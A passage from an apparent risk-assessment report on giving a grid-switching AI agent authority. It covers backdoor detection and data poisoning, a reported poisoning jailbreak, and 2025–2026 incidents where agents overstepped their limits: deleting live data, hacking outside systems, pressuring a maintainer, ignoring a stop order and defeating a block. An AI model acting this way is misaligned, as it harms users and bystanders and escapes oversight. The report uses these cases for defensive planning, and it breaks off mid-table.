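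*Trigger inversion* searches for a small pattern that pushes the model towards one particular output when added to many different inputs. Such a pattern may be a trigger. The search takes a lot of computing and relies on the trigger being small and consistent. For language models, a program called BAIT searches for the hidden output instead. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of that output, and checks whether the model continues it with the same text, with unusual confidence, after many unrelated prompts.

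The programme scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In the table, the weight analysis figures come from one team's method, and the trigger inversion figures come from the best team in each round.

| Type of model | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
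|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Not listed | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Processing text, before large language models | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Acting in a simulated world | 0.95 to 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Detecting malware or hostile network traffic | 0.72 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| Large language models | Not listed | 1.00 |

The last row is the most relevant to the distributor, but also the most misleading. Two teams ranked the language models perfectly, and BAIT scored 0.98 in a wider trial on 125 models, against an average of 0.61 for older methods. Yet Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security crisis. Both can be true because the competition used a kind of backdoor that is easy to detect. The trigger and the output were fixed text, and the backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time.

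The testers then tried the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00 before, on language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Only 12 models met the conditions for this trial, and scores hardly dropped in a similar test on older question-answering models. But an attacker who wants to cut off a town doesn't need a backdoor that works 95% of the time. If he can present the trigger repeatedly, one that works occasionally is enough, and it may be harder to find.

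The programme also left out agents, models with more than about seven billion parameters, and models trained to reason at length. The distributor's agent may well belong to all three groups.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Models can develop weaknesses that look like backdoors even when no attacker has planted them. An image model that has seen cows mostly on grass may come to rely on the grass to identify them. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts *natural trojans*, and an attacker who discovers one may be able to exploit it like a planted trigger. In one analysis, an image classifier's performance on military facilities changed markedly for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning.

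The programme's testers suspected that these flaws might explain some of the false alarms. In nine of the twelve rounds they analysed, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as poisoned by at least half the teams. The testers did not establish that those models contained natural trojans. But in a separate experiment with traffic-sign models, they found that small patches added to a picture could cause errors in clean models about as often as in poisoned ones.

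An alarm therefore does not prove that someone tampered with the model, and the distributor should investigate before it accuses a supplier. An attacker can also manipulate a model that nobody has tampered with. If the agent opens the wrong breaker whenever a fault report contains a certain odd phrase, customers lose power whether someone planted the flaw or it arose by chance.

Removing a backdoor is even harder than finding one. In TrojAI's repair contest, a team's score was the share of the backdoor's success it eliminated multiplied by the share of the model's general ability it preserved, so a perfect repair scored 1. The best listed entry for language models scored about 0.52. The distributor should reject any model with a confirmed backdoor, even if it has been repaired.

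### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose the distributor has its model scanned for backdoors and the scan finds nothing. How much this should lower its estimate of the risk depends on three figures, all assumed here. Before the scan, the distributor puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%. The detector finds 80% of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models.

Imagine 10,000 such models. A hundred have a backdoor, and the detector misses 20 of them. The other 9,900 are clean, and 9,405 of these pass. Altogether 9,425 models pass, and 20 of them have a backdoor:

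P(backdoor | clean scan) = (0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.002

The clean scan reduced the chance of hidden tampering from 1% to about 0.2%. An alarm would have raised it to only about 14%, because false alarms outnumber correct ones 495 to 80.

The probability of a backdoor after a clean scan depends heavily on the probability assumed before it. If the distributor had started at 10%, a clean scan would have left 2.3%, and if it had started at 0.1%, the scan would have left 0.02%. If an attacker with a backdoor would use it against the hospital's circuits once a year, then starting from 1%, the expected rate after a clean scan is one harmful command in about 470 years. Starting from 10%, it is one in 44 years, which exceeds the illustrative limit of one in 50 years. The same scan result can therefore support either granting or refusing access. These rates are averages over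 the possibilities that the model has a backdoor and that it does not. If it does, so does every copy that other distributors have bought.

Nobody knows the right starting figure. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers have not yet appeared in the wild, and that scans of models from public collections found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. But those scans could count only what their detectors could find. Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks have already begun. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 reportedly got around the safety rules of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code collections that its developer used for training. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and even if it is accurate, one success is not enough to estimate how often such attacks occur.

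A longer record would help less here than it does with contractors' accidents, because attackers choose their targets. They have reason to put more effort into a model that many grid operators use than into an average one, and that effort may grow as more operators adopt it. The distributor can still do the calculation if it tries several starting figures and writes down which ones would change its decision.

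The 80% detection rate is uncertain too. If the detector could not recognise a type of backdoor, it would flag 5% of the models containing it, the same rate as for clean models, and a clean result would leave the chance of a backdoor unchanged at 1%. A second scan helps only if it fails in different cases. Two fully independent scans of the assumed quality would reduce that chance from 1% to about 0.04%, but repeating the same method might add nothing. TrojAI's testers found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, which is a reason to use a different method for the second scan.

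### What a buyer can ask for

Because no scan can show for certain whether a model has been tampered with, Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence: careful sourcing of data, checks on where a model came from, filtering and monitoring during use, and testing by a dedicated team or certification body before critical deployment. The distributor can request some of these measures from its supplier.

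The distributor can ask for *provenance records*, which set out what data went into the model, where it came from, and who handled the model afterwards. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens in search of 250 bad documents, so the records will not show that the data was clean. But if someone later discovers that a source was poisoned, the supplier can use the records to check whether its model used that source. The records for fine-tuning deserve more attention because that data set is far smaller. If the distributor supplies its own switching logs and manuals, its engineers may be able to review all of it.

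*Signed weights* expose tampering after training. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. The distributor recomputes the fingerprint before loading the model to reveal any changes made since signing. This protects against someone who swaps the files on a hosting platform or publishes a doctored copy under a similar name. It doesn't protect against poisoned training data or a dishonest developer, because the developer would sign a model that already contained the backdoor. The tools and other software around the model need the same checks, since ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that compromised third-party components can be very hard to detect.

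For *independent scans*, the distributor should ask who ran them, which methods they used, how those methods performed on models of the same size and type, and whether the testers tried backdoors that work only occasionally. Without these details, the distributor cannot use a result of "no backdoor found" in the calculation.

Many agents run on a model that stays on the developer's servers. In that case the distributor never holds the weights, so it cannot verify a signature or commission a full scan by itself. Its contract would have to require the developer to arrange these checks and to give notice before changing the model. A scan of one version is not evidence about the next, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks would need to renew the evidence just as often.

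Suppliers may be unable to meet all of these requests. Banerjee and Aarne consider data auditing, model auditing and the security of AI developers' own systems all significantly underdeveloped, and they doubt that commercial incentives alone will fix this. If the supplier can provide only part of the evidence, the distributor should record what is missing and use a higher starting figure in its calculation. It should also design the access controls assuming that someone else may at some point direct the agent.

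## Unauthorised and damaging actions by agents: the record of 2025 and 2026

Agents have also done damage when no attacker was directing them. Most of the well-known cases date from 2026, and many happened during AI companies' own tests. For each case, the distributor should compare the access the agent held with the access its own control-room manager wants.

### The main incidents

Almost every account comes from someone with a stake in the incident. Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he blames a coding agent for deleting his company's live database, and also blames the cloud provider that stored it. Google Threat Intelligence Group described the theft of access tokens from Drift, an AI sales agent. An access token is a string of characters that lets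 a program into an account without a password.

In the other cases, AI companies mostly reported on themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* and AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* collect statements about the remaining cases.

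| Incident | Access the agent held | What happened, and the damage | Who noticed or disclosed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Tokens for its customers' sales records | Thieves stole the tokens and exported large volumes of data; over 700 organisations potentially affected | Drift's maker, Salesloft, confirmed it 11 days after it began |
| PocketOS, late April 2026 | Cloud storage, including live data | A coding agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds; 30 hours of disruption | The founder described it publicly the next day |
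| Google's test, May 2026 | An internet connection left on by mistake | A Gemini model got into three real companies' systems | Google disclosed it about four months later |
| Australian Medicare statistics, June 2026 | The internet, for research on public figures | An OpenAI agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server; OpenAI found no sign that it reached patient records | OpenAI told the government on 10 September, about three months later |
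| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A test environment without internet access, under reduced safeguards | About 700 OpenAI agents took part; they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and some private data | Hugging Face disclosed it eight days after it began; OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days after that |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | An internet connection left on by mistake | Claude models got into real systems in four incidents | Anthropic disclosed three in July; a September review found a fourth, from January |
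| Meta's test, 2026 | An internet connection left on by mistake | A model got into another company's systems and changed them | Meta confirmed a press report in August |

Some of these entries are uncertain. CyberScoop reports that a Google analyst called the 700 organisations in the Drift case "potentially impacted", so fewer may have lost data. Field Effect, a security company, reports that the theft also reached a second Drift product, for email, as Google confirmed nine days after Salesloft's announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the cloud provider restored PocketOS's data and widened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours. AI Central says that OpenAI had known about the Medicare access for three months before it told the government, but accounts conflict on when OpenAI found out.

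Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the identification of its models as the source three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. However, one OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May.

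### Operators of critical services

There appears to be no public report of a power, water or transport company suffering an outage caused by its own AI agent. The nearest candidates are a series of failures that hit the United States within about a week in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) lists failures affecting Microsoft's email, flights across the country, banking at JPMorgan Chase and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA).

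Federal officials attributed most of these failures to routine software patches and ageing hardware, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. The aviation regulator grounded flights because a newly installed router had overloaded its network. Microsoft blamed an old software bug that caused problems when traffic moved to servers with reduced capacity.

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said on television that AI was the likely cause of the recent outages. According to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages*, he was relying on a remark by someone in the technology industry whom he did not name. An indirect link is more plausible. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that IT teams are rushing to fix security flaws that AI has uncovered, and that some of their patches cause failures.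 Those failures are a real downside of AI, but they are not evidence about agents with privileged access.

The lack of a case at a utility is only weak reassurance, because nobody publishes how many utilities have given agents control of equipment. If, for illustration, ten had done so for a year, each with a 5% risk of a serious incident, the chance that none had one would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A clean record would therefore be more likely than not, even at a risk far above anything the distributor could accept.

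### A test in which agents left their task

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one exercise that went wrong in July 2026. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations on the internet, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began and stopped all the runs within an hour.

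The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents to avoid real targets. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to wrongly conclude that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its task. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

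The 19 actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined. Even the 21% is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity.

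AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and it writes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models' abilities grew. The distributor could make the same mistake if it upgraded its agent's model but left the permissions unchanged.

### Excess permission

The PocketOS agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent had a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, without asking anyone. The volume held the live database. The same command also deleted the backups, so they did not help at first. Work on a staging copy should not require the power to delete live data. Without that power, the agent's bad decision would have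 set a developer back by an afternoon.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who heads alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest changes to her email inbox and wait for her approval. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) reports that it erased several hundred emails instead. She typed commands on her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer and shut it down. The agent could fail to follow her instruction to wait, but it could not have deleted any messages if it had lacked permission to delete them. Apollo Research suggests that an email assistant should archive messages and never delete them, which would have prevented the loss.

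People also grant agents more permission than they realise. Mint describes a reviewer whose Meta agent accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. He had set a permission to "always" but thought the agent would still check with him before accepting offers. A control engineer could make the same mistake during a storm if approval prompts kept interrupting her.

### Stolen credentials

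The thieves used the Drift agent's tokens directly to access whatever the tokens allowed. The agent did not misbehave, and a better model would not have prevented the theft. By contrast, the attacker who took about $175,000 through Bankr, a wallet assistant that makes payments on command, had to get the assistant itself to act.

An agent that can open switches holds a credential for doing so, and a thief who copies that credential can use it without deceiving the model. Evidence about the model's behaviour therefore does not address this risk. The Drift theft also shows how a shared supplier can spread the damage. If several distributors bought the same switching agent and its vendor held all their credentials, one theft could give the thief access to every distributor's network.

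### Misconfigured tests

Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to test environments that were mistakenly connected to the internet. In Google's test, the internet address made up for a fictional target also belonged to a real company. Meta said that Irregular, a firm that runs tests for it, had misconfigured the environment.

How much blame falls on the models depends on which explanation is correct. If a model attacks a real company because it believes the company is the target of an exercise, it is following its instructions, and the fault lies with whoever set up the exercise. If it recognises that the company is a bystander and attacks anyway, the problem lies with the model, and a better test environment would only conceal it. AISI could not determine which had happened in its own incident. It described its analysis of whether the agents thought they were in a fictional scenario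 as giving "a mixed picture".

Connecting a test to live systems is also an old mistake, unrelated to AI. In November 2026 Workday, which provides personnel software, had to lock out customers after a test of its disaster recovery site connected to live databases. The distributor would test a switching agent on a simulator, and if the simulator was accidentally left connected to the real network, a failed test could cause a blackout.

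### Pursuing a task beyond its scope

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident on a message board they had set up without permission. OpenAI concludes that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some turned to riskier methods as they went on. It also found that earlier training had reinforced similar kinds of cheating, which may have contributed.

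Some of the agents noted in their written reasoning that an attack on an outside company was probably unauthorised, but the attack continued. The same thing happened in other cases from June that OpenAI disclosed in October. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, one model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and paid for something with it after considering whether it had permission. Another was asked to find public information but downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. A government website blocked a third model's request, and the model kept trying until it had obtained 24 years of data on hospital beds.

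Impossible tasks only partly explain this behaviour, because some agents in AISI's exercise overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. The distributor's switching agent could still face such a task. During a storm, it might meet a fault for which every permitted plan would overload a cable. The agent should then stop and call an engineer, but these incidents give reason to doubt that it would reliably do so.

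In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that call this kind of overreach a *control incident*. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains the term as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight without direction from an operator or an attacker. The Hugging Face breach fits that definition, but the Drift theft does not. A distributor that records the two kinds of incident separately will find it easier to see which safeguard failed.

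### Why the incidents do not give a rate

The distributor's list of actions still needs a column for likelihood. To estimate likelihood from the record, the distributor would have to divide the number of harmful actions by the total number of actions agents took, but it has an incomplete count of harmful actions and no count of the total.

By May 2026, the research nonprofit METR had 44 incidents in its database in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intent, according to Mint. That is about one incident in 23,000 tasks if the agents performed a million tasks, or one in 23 million if they performed a billion. The break-even rate calculated earlier for letting the switching agent act rather than only advise was one harmful command in 8,000. The first incident rate is close enough to that to be worrying and the second is far below it, but no published data show which is closer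 to the true rate.

The count of incidents is incomplete because companies mostly choose what to report, and a company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents by mid-October. A month later California sued the company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state counted 27 public reports and alleged that OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. If the state is right, the public had heard of about a third of the cases, but no court has tested the claim, and a loss of control need not mean a successful attack. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

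Reports also arrive late. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI identified or published them months later. A low count for recent months may therefore mean only that nobody has found or published the incidents yet.

It is unclear what to count as one incident. The Hugging Face breach is a single incident, but it involved about 700 agents, and investigators recovered some 17,600 actions. Public databases also introduce errors because they depend on press reports. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists significant data loss, although PocketOS later recovered its data. A separate incident database reproduces a Cyber Security News report that dates the deletion to Friday 25 April 2026, but 25 April was a Saturday.

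The November outages show how much a baseline can change the meaning of a count, and nobody has a comparable baseline for agent incidents. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable". But Rob Karas, a CISA official, said his team had compared the week with the previous 52 weeks and found only slightly more outages than usual, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*.

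AISI's exercise does have a known number of runs, so it gives true rates, but only for its own conditions. Most of the other test incidents also involved research models or cyber exercises with weakened safeguards, which probably makes agents look more dangerous than a finished product would be. The tests are also biased in the other direction, because those agents had to break into a system before they could harm it, while the switching agent would start with permission to operate the equipment.

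Surveys by security vendors do not provide the percentage the distributor needs. Il Foglio cites a report by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, as finding that 60% of organisations do not know how to stop a misbehaving agent quickly. That figure describes how prepared organisations are, rather than how often agents misbehave. IBM, which also sells security services, found that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, according to AI Central. This does not show that poor controls cause breaches, because the equivalent figure for organisations without a breach is missing, and if it were also 92%, the controls would have made no difference.

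The distributor can add causes from this record to its list of what could go wrong. In the likelihood column, it should write "unknown" and try several values, as it did for the chance of a backdoor. While the agent only advises, the distributor can start its own count by logging every plan the agent proposes and having an engineer mark those that would have cut supply or gone beyond the fault in question.

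## Setting the limit on residual risk

The distributor does not know how often its agent would do harm, but it can still set a limit, because the limit is a decision about how much harm to allow. Legislation may not supply the figure. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires only that the residual risk be judged acceptable. Older industries have turned that judgement into numbers by fixing an absolute limit, requiring operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonable, or comparing a new system with the present one.

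### Ceilings, reasonable effort and comparison

An *absolute limit* is a level of risk above which an activity must stop or change, whatever its benefits. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. He recommended that the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish tolerable levels of risk, because he thought that public opinion should underlie such judgements, as HSE later recounted. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives figures for industry in general:

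| Event | Frequency | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | Unacceptable above this, except for unusual groups |
| Death of a particular member of the public, on whom others impose the risk | 1 in 10,000 a year | Unacceptable above this |
| Death of a particular person, worker or public | 1 in a million a year | Broadly acceptable below this |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | Intolerable above this |

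HSE describes these limits as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and they make poor targets. According to the consultancy Risktec, the figure of 1 in 1,000 approximated the risk that miners, quarry workers, demolition workers and deep-sea fishermen already ran. It was based on the most dangerous trades rather than on a principle of fairness. Most industries are far safer. In the late 1990s, a member of the British public had a 1 in 1.51 million chance each year of dying from a gas fire, explosion or poisoning. A distributor that exposed its customers to an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 would be within HSE's limit but still about 150 times as dangerous as the gas supply was then.

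HSE calls a risk between the ceiling and "broadly acceptable" *tolerable*, provided the operator keeps it *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). This means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for chemical sites and has since withdrawn, reduces the test to two questions for the operator: what more can I do, and why have I not done it?

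Suppose a large outage costs the distributor's customers £2 million, and a second check on the agent's commands would cut the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.5%. The check is worth £10,000 a year. If it costs £30,000 a year, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it, because a cost of three times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. The withdrawn guidance mentions a suggestion that the multiple could be as high as ten for risks close to the ceiling.

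Under ALARP, an operator cannot treat meeting the ceiling as good enough. But ALARP alone sets no upper limit, so if every safeguard were expensive, an operator could argue that a very high risk was as low as practicable. HSE therefore applies the ceiling first.

European transport regulators instead require a new system to be "at least as good" overall as the existing one, a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB. It suits a field with little accident data for the new technology, because the old technology has a record to compare against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes this principle as related to the comparisons that AI developers now make.

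The distributor would have to choose its comparison honestly, because the test is much stricter when the alternative is an advising agent, as seen in the break-even rates. A test of "overall" risk can also hide a transfer of risk. If the agent shortened hundreds of suburban outages but slightly raised the chance of the hospital losing its supply, total customer-hours without power might fall while the patients became less safe. A separate ceiling on the risk to the hospital's circuits would prevent this. It is sensible to treat the comparison as a minimum requirement, set a ceiling for harms that nobody should accept in exchange for gains elsewhere, and use ALARP to reduce the risk further.

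### What AI developers set instead

Companies that build the most capable AI models mostly set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. One such level is being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the harm itself. The same capabilities can carry very different risks depending on how a model is used. If one company uses a model to summarise fault reports and another lets the same model open breakers on a power grid, only the second use can black out a town.

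*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company stated its tolerance for risk as a severity combined with a probability. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did not state what chance of such harm it would accept. The companies also did not specify any measurable standard for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

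None of the 12 companies showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the residual risk below its tolerance. Google DeepMind came closest, scoring 50% on this criterion, because it gave reasons linking its security levels to particular threats. Half scored 10% or less.

Stelling and colleagues based their scores on written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and took their criteria from a framework whose lead author is one of the reviewers. Companies also revise these documents, so an individual score can go out of date quickly. But the absence of a stated probability does not depend on the scoring criteria. Ziosi and colleagues reached a similar view in a 2026 review of the wider literature. They found that capability thresholds often leave out the circumstances of use and the attackers a system will face, which makes safeguards harder to justify. Developers also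 often omit a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in a model and safeguards that fail. The two reviews share an author, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Developers can reasonably defend using capability thresholds, because they can measure a model's abilities before release but cannot know where each customer will install it, and there is no accident record for the catastrophes that worry them most. The distributor is better placed to estimate risk because it knows which switches the agent could reach, who depends on them and how long repairs take. If a vendor reports that its model falls below a capability threshold, the distributor learns something about the model but very little about its own residual risk.

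The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed also let each company take its competitors' practices into account. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, the extra risk from one more model may be small. Ziosi and colleagues call this extra risk *marginal risk* and warn that a shifting baseline can let the total climb unnoticed. If each distributor in a chain accepts 10% more risk than the one before, the risk grows to 2.6 times its original level after ten steps, yet every distributor can claim that it added hardly anything. Aviation avoids this because the regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

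### A limit for the switching agent

The distributor decides that the agent may cause at most one major outage in 100 years, where a major outage is one that cuts off at least 10,000 customers. Suppose its engineers have caused one in about 50 years, so this limit is twice as strict as their record. (All the figures for the distributor remain illustrative.) One outage in 100 years is 0.01 a year, and the agent would take 20,000 actions a year:

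0.01 ÷ 20,000 = 0.0000005

The agent may therefore cause a major outage in at most one of every 2 million actions. This limit is 250 times as strict as the break-even rate of one in 8,000, at which an agent that acts would do no better than one that only advises. The limit is stricter because, at the break-even rate, losses from outages would cancel out everything the agent saves.

The same division works for other harms. The table includes the two limits already suggested for harmful commands and adds one for repair crews, because closing a switch can kill someone without cutting anyone's supply. For the crews, the distributor uses HSE's broadly acceptable risk of death, one in a million a year for each worker, which comes to 0.0002 deaths a year across 200 workers.

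| Harm from the agent | Limit per year | Limit per action |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful command that takes effect | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| A harmful command on the hospital's circuits | 0.02 (one in 50 years) | 1 in a million |
| A major outage | 0.01 (one in 100 years) | 1 in 2 million |
| The death of a crew member | 0.0002 (one in 5,000 years) | 1 in 100 million |

The yearly limits should stay fixed, because the limits per action depend on how many actions the agent takes. If the control-room manager later wants 200,000 actions a year, each action has to be ten times as safe. The limit per action should also be calculated using only the actions that could cause the harm in question. If only 2,000 of the 20,000 actions touch equipment that could cause a major outage, those 2,000 can each carry a risk of up to one in 200,000. A vendor's error rate averaged over thousands of harmless actions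 is therefore weak evidence of how safe the dangerous ones are.

A limit of one major outage in 100 years means a 1% chance every year, including the first, and about a 10% chance over a ten-year contract. This limit covers only one agent. Ten systems at the same limit would together cause a major outage every ten years on average, so the distributor needs to set a combined limit for all of them before it gives this one a share.

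A limit that looks strict can still fail HSE's test for individuals. Suppose a customer depends on a ventilator at home, every major outage would reach her, and she has a 1 in 100 chance of dying in each. If the agent causes 0.01 major outages a year, her yearly risk from it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is exactly HSE's ceiling for the public. A backup battery that cut her chance of dying in each outage to 1 in 1,000 would lower her yearly risk to 1 in 100,000, which is tolerable if the distributor can show that nothing further is reasonably practicable. Buying her a battery would cost far less than making the agent ten times as reliable.

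HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people is stricter. If a major outage in a heatwave could kill that many, one every 100 years would be 50 times too often. HSE based the limit on the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and warns that it may not be valid for very different risks. The distributor should find out whether any outage the agent could cause might kill that many people, but it should not adopt the limit automatically.

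### How reliable the interlock must be

No language model is likely to meet a limit of one death in 100 million actions by its own good judgement. Most of the work falls to the interlock that blocks the agent from closing a switch on a line that carries a repair tag. Engineers rate protective devices of this kind by *safety integrity level*, or SIL, under the international standard IEC 61508. One part of it, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), offers several methods for working out which level a device needs. The equipment makers Pepperl+Fuchs and PR electronics publish the bands:

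| Level | Device needed once a year or less: chance that it fails when needed | Device needed more often: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

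Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the permitted chance of failure for a rarely needed device as the tolerable rate of accidents divided by the rate at which the device is needed. Suppose the agent tries to close a switch onto a repair crew once a year, and each success would kill one person. With a limit of 0.0002 accidents a year, the interlock may fail in 0.0002 ÷ 1 of those attempts, or one in 5,000, which requires SIL 3. If the agent tried more often, the hourly column would apply. The same limit is about 2 in 100 million per hour, which also requires SIL 3.

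The limit on major outages, 0.01 a year, is about one in 880,000 hours. In the hourly column, that rate would qualify a protective device for only SIL 1, the lowest level, even though "one in 2 million actions" sounds strict. The distributor still cannot call the agent a SIL 1 device, because the standard also requires engineers to control design faults throughout development, which is impossible if they cannot read the agent's rules.

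### Why a frequency limit fails against an attacker

All of these limits are based on the assumption that harm occurs at random among the agent's actions. This is a fair assumption for an agent that misreads an unusual fault report, but a bad one for an attacker, who decides which action will do the harm and when.

Suppose the agent meets its limit exactly and, when no one is attacking it, causes a major outage once in 2 million actions. An attacker then finds a sentence that makes the agent open a breaker whenever it reads that sentence in a fault report. He needs only one of the agent's 20,000 actions a year, and he can wait for a freezing night when the repair crews are already busy. Doubling the number of routine actions would halve the average rate of harm per action, but the attacker could still do just as much damage.

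Estimating the frequency of attacks instead would not help the distributor much. Its earlier calculation for hidden backdoors depends on a starting figure that nobody knows, and different values could put the expected rate of attacks after a clean scan above or below the limit.

### Assuming that the agent is hostile

The distributor therefore needs a second criterion, which does not depend on the chance of an attack. Even if the agent were wholly under hostile control, the worst it could do with its permissions before someone stopped it must be tolerable.

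The criterion extends David C's advice to designers, who should assume that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. It also has a precedent in safety regulation. Where the likelihood of harm is too uncertain to estimate, HSE allows assessors to assume that a credible scenario will happen. The scenario can range from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one, depending on how uncertain they are. For example, they may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer and control it strictly. HSE was writing about chemicals and industrial accidents, and its document does not cover AI agents. In separate guidance, HSE limits an employer's duty to causes of harm that are reasonably foreseeable. After the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026, an operator would struggle to argue that an agent acting against its owner is unforeseeable.

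To apply the criterion, the distributor starts from everything the agent's credentials allow, including anything its instructions forbid. It then works out how long the agent could act before someone notices, decides what to do and cuts the connection. It looks for the worst sequence of commands that fits into that time, assuming the worst moment of the year. It may count a safeguard only if neither the agent nor anyone directing it can switch the safeguard off. The distributor can therefore count the interlock, but not the model's training, instructions or reports of its own actions.

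Suppose the network serves 400,000 customers and engineers would need ten minutes to stop a rogue agent. The table compares the agent the manager requested with a narrower version that handles only irregular faults, one at a time.

| | Agent as requested | Narrower agent |
|---|---|---|
| Switches it can operate | All of them | Those around the fault in hand, never on the hospital's circuits |
| Commands in ten minutes | 600, at one a second | 10, because a separate device allows one a minute |
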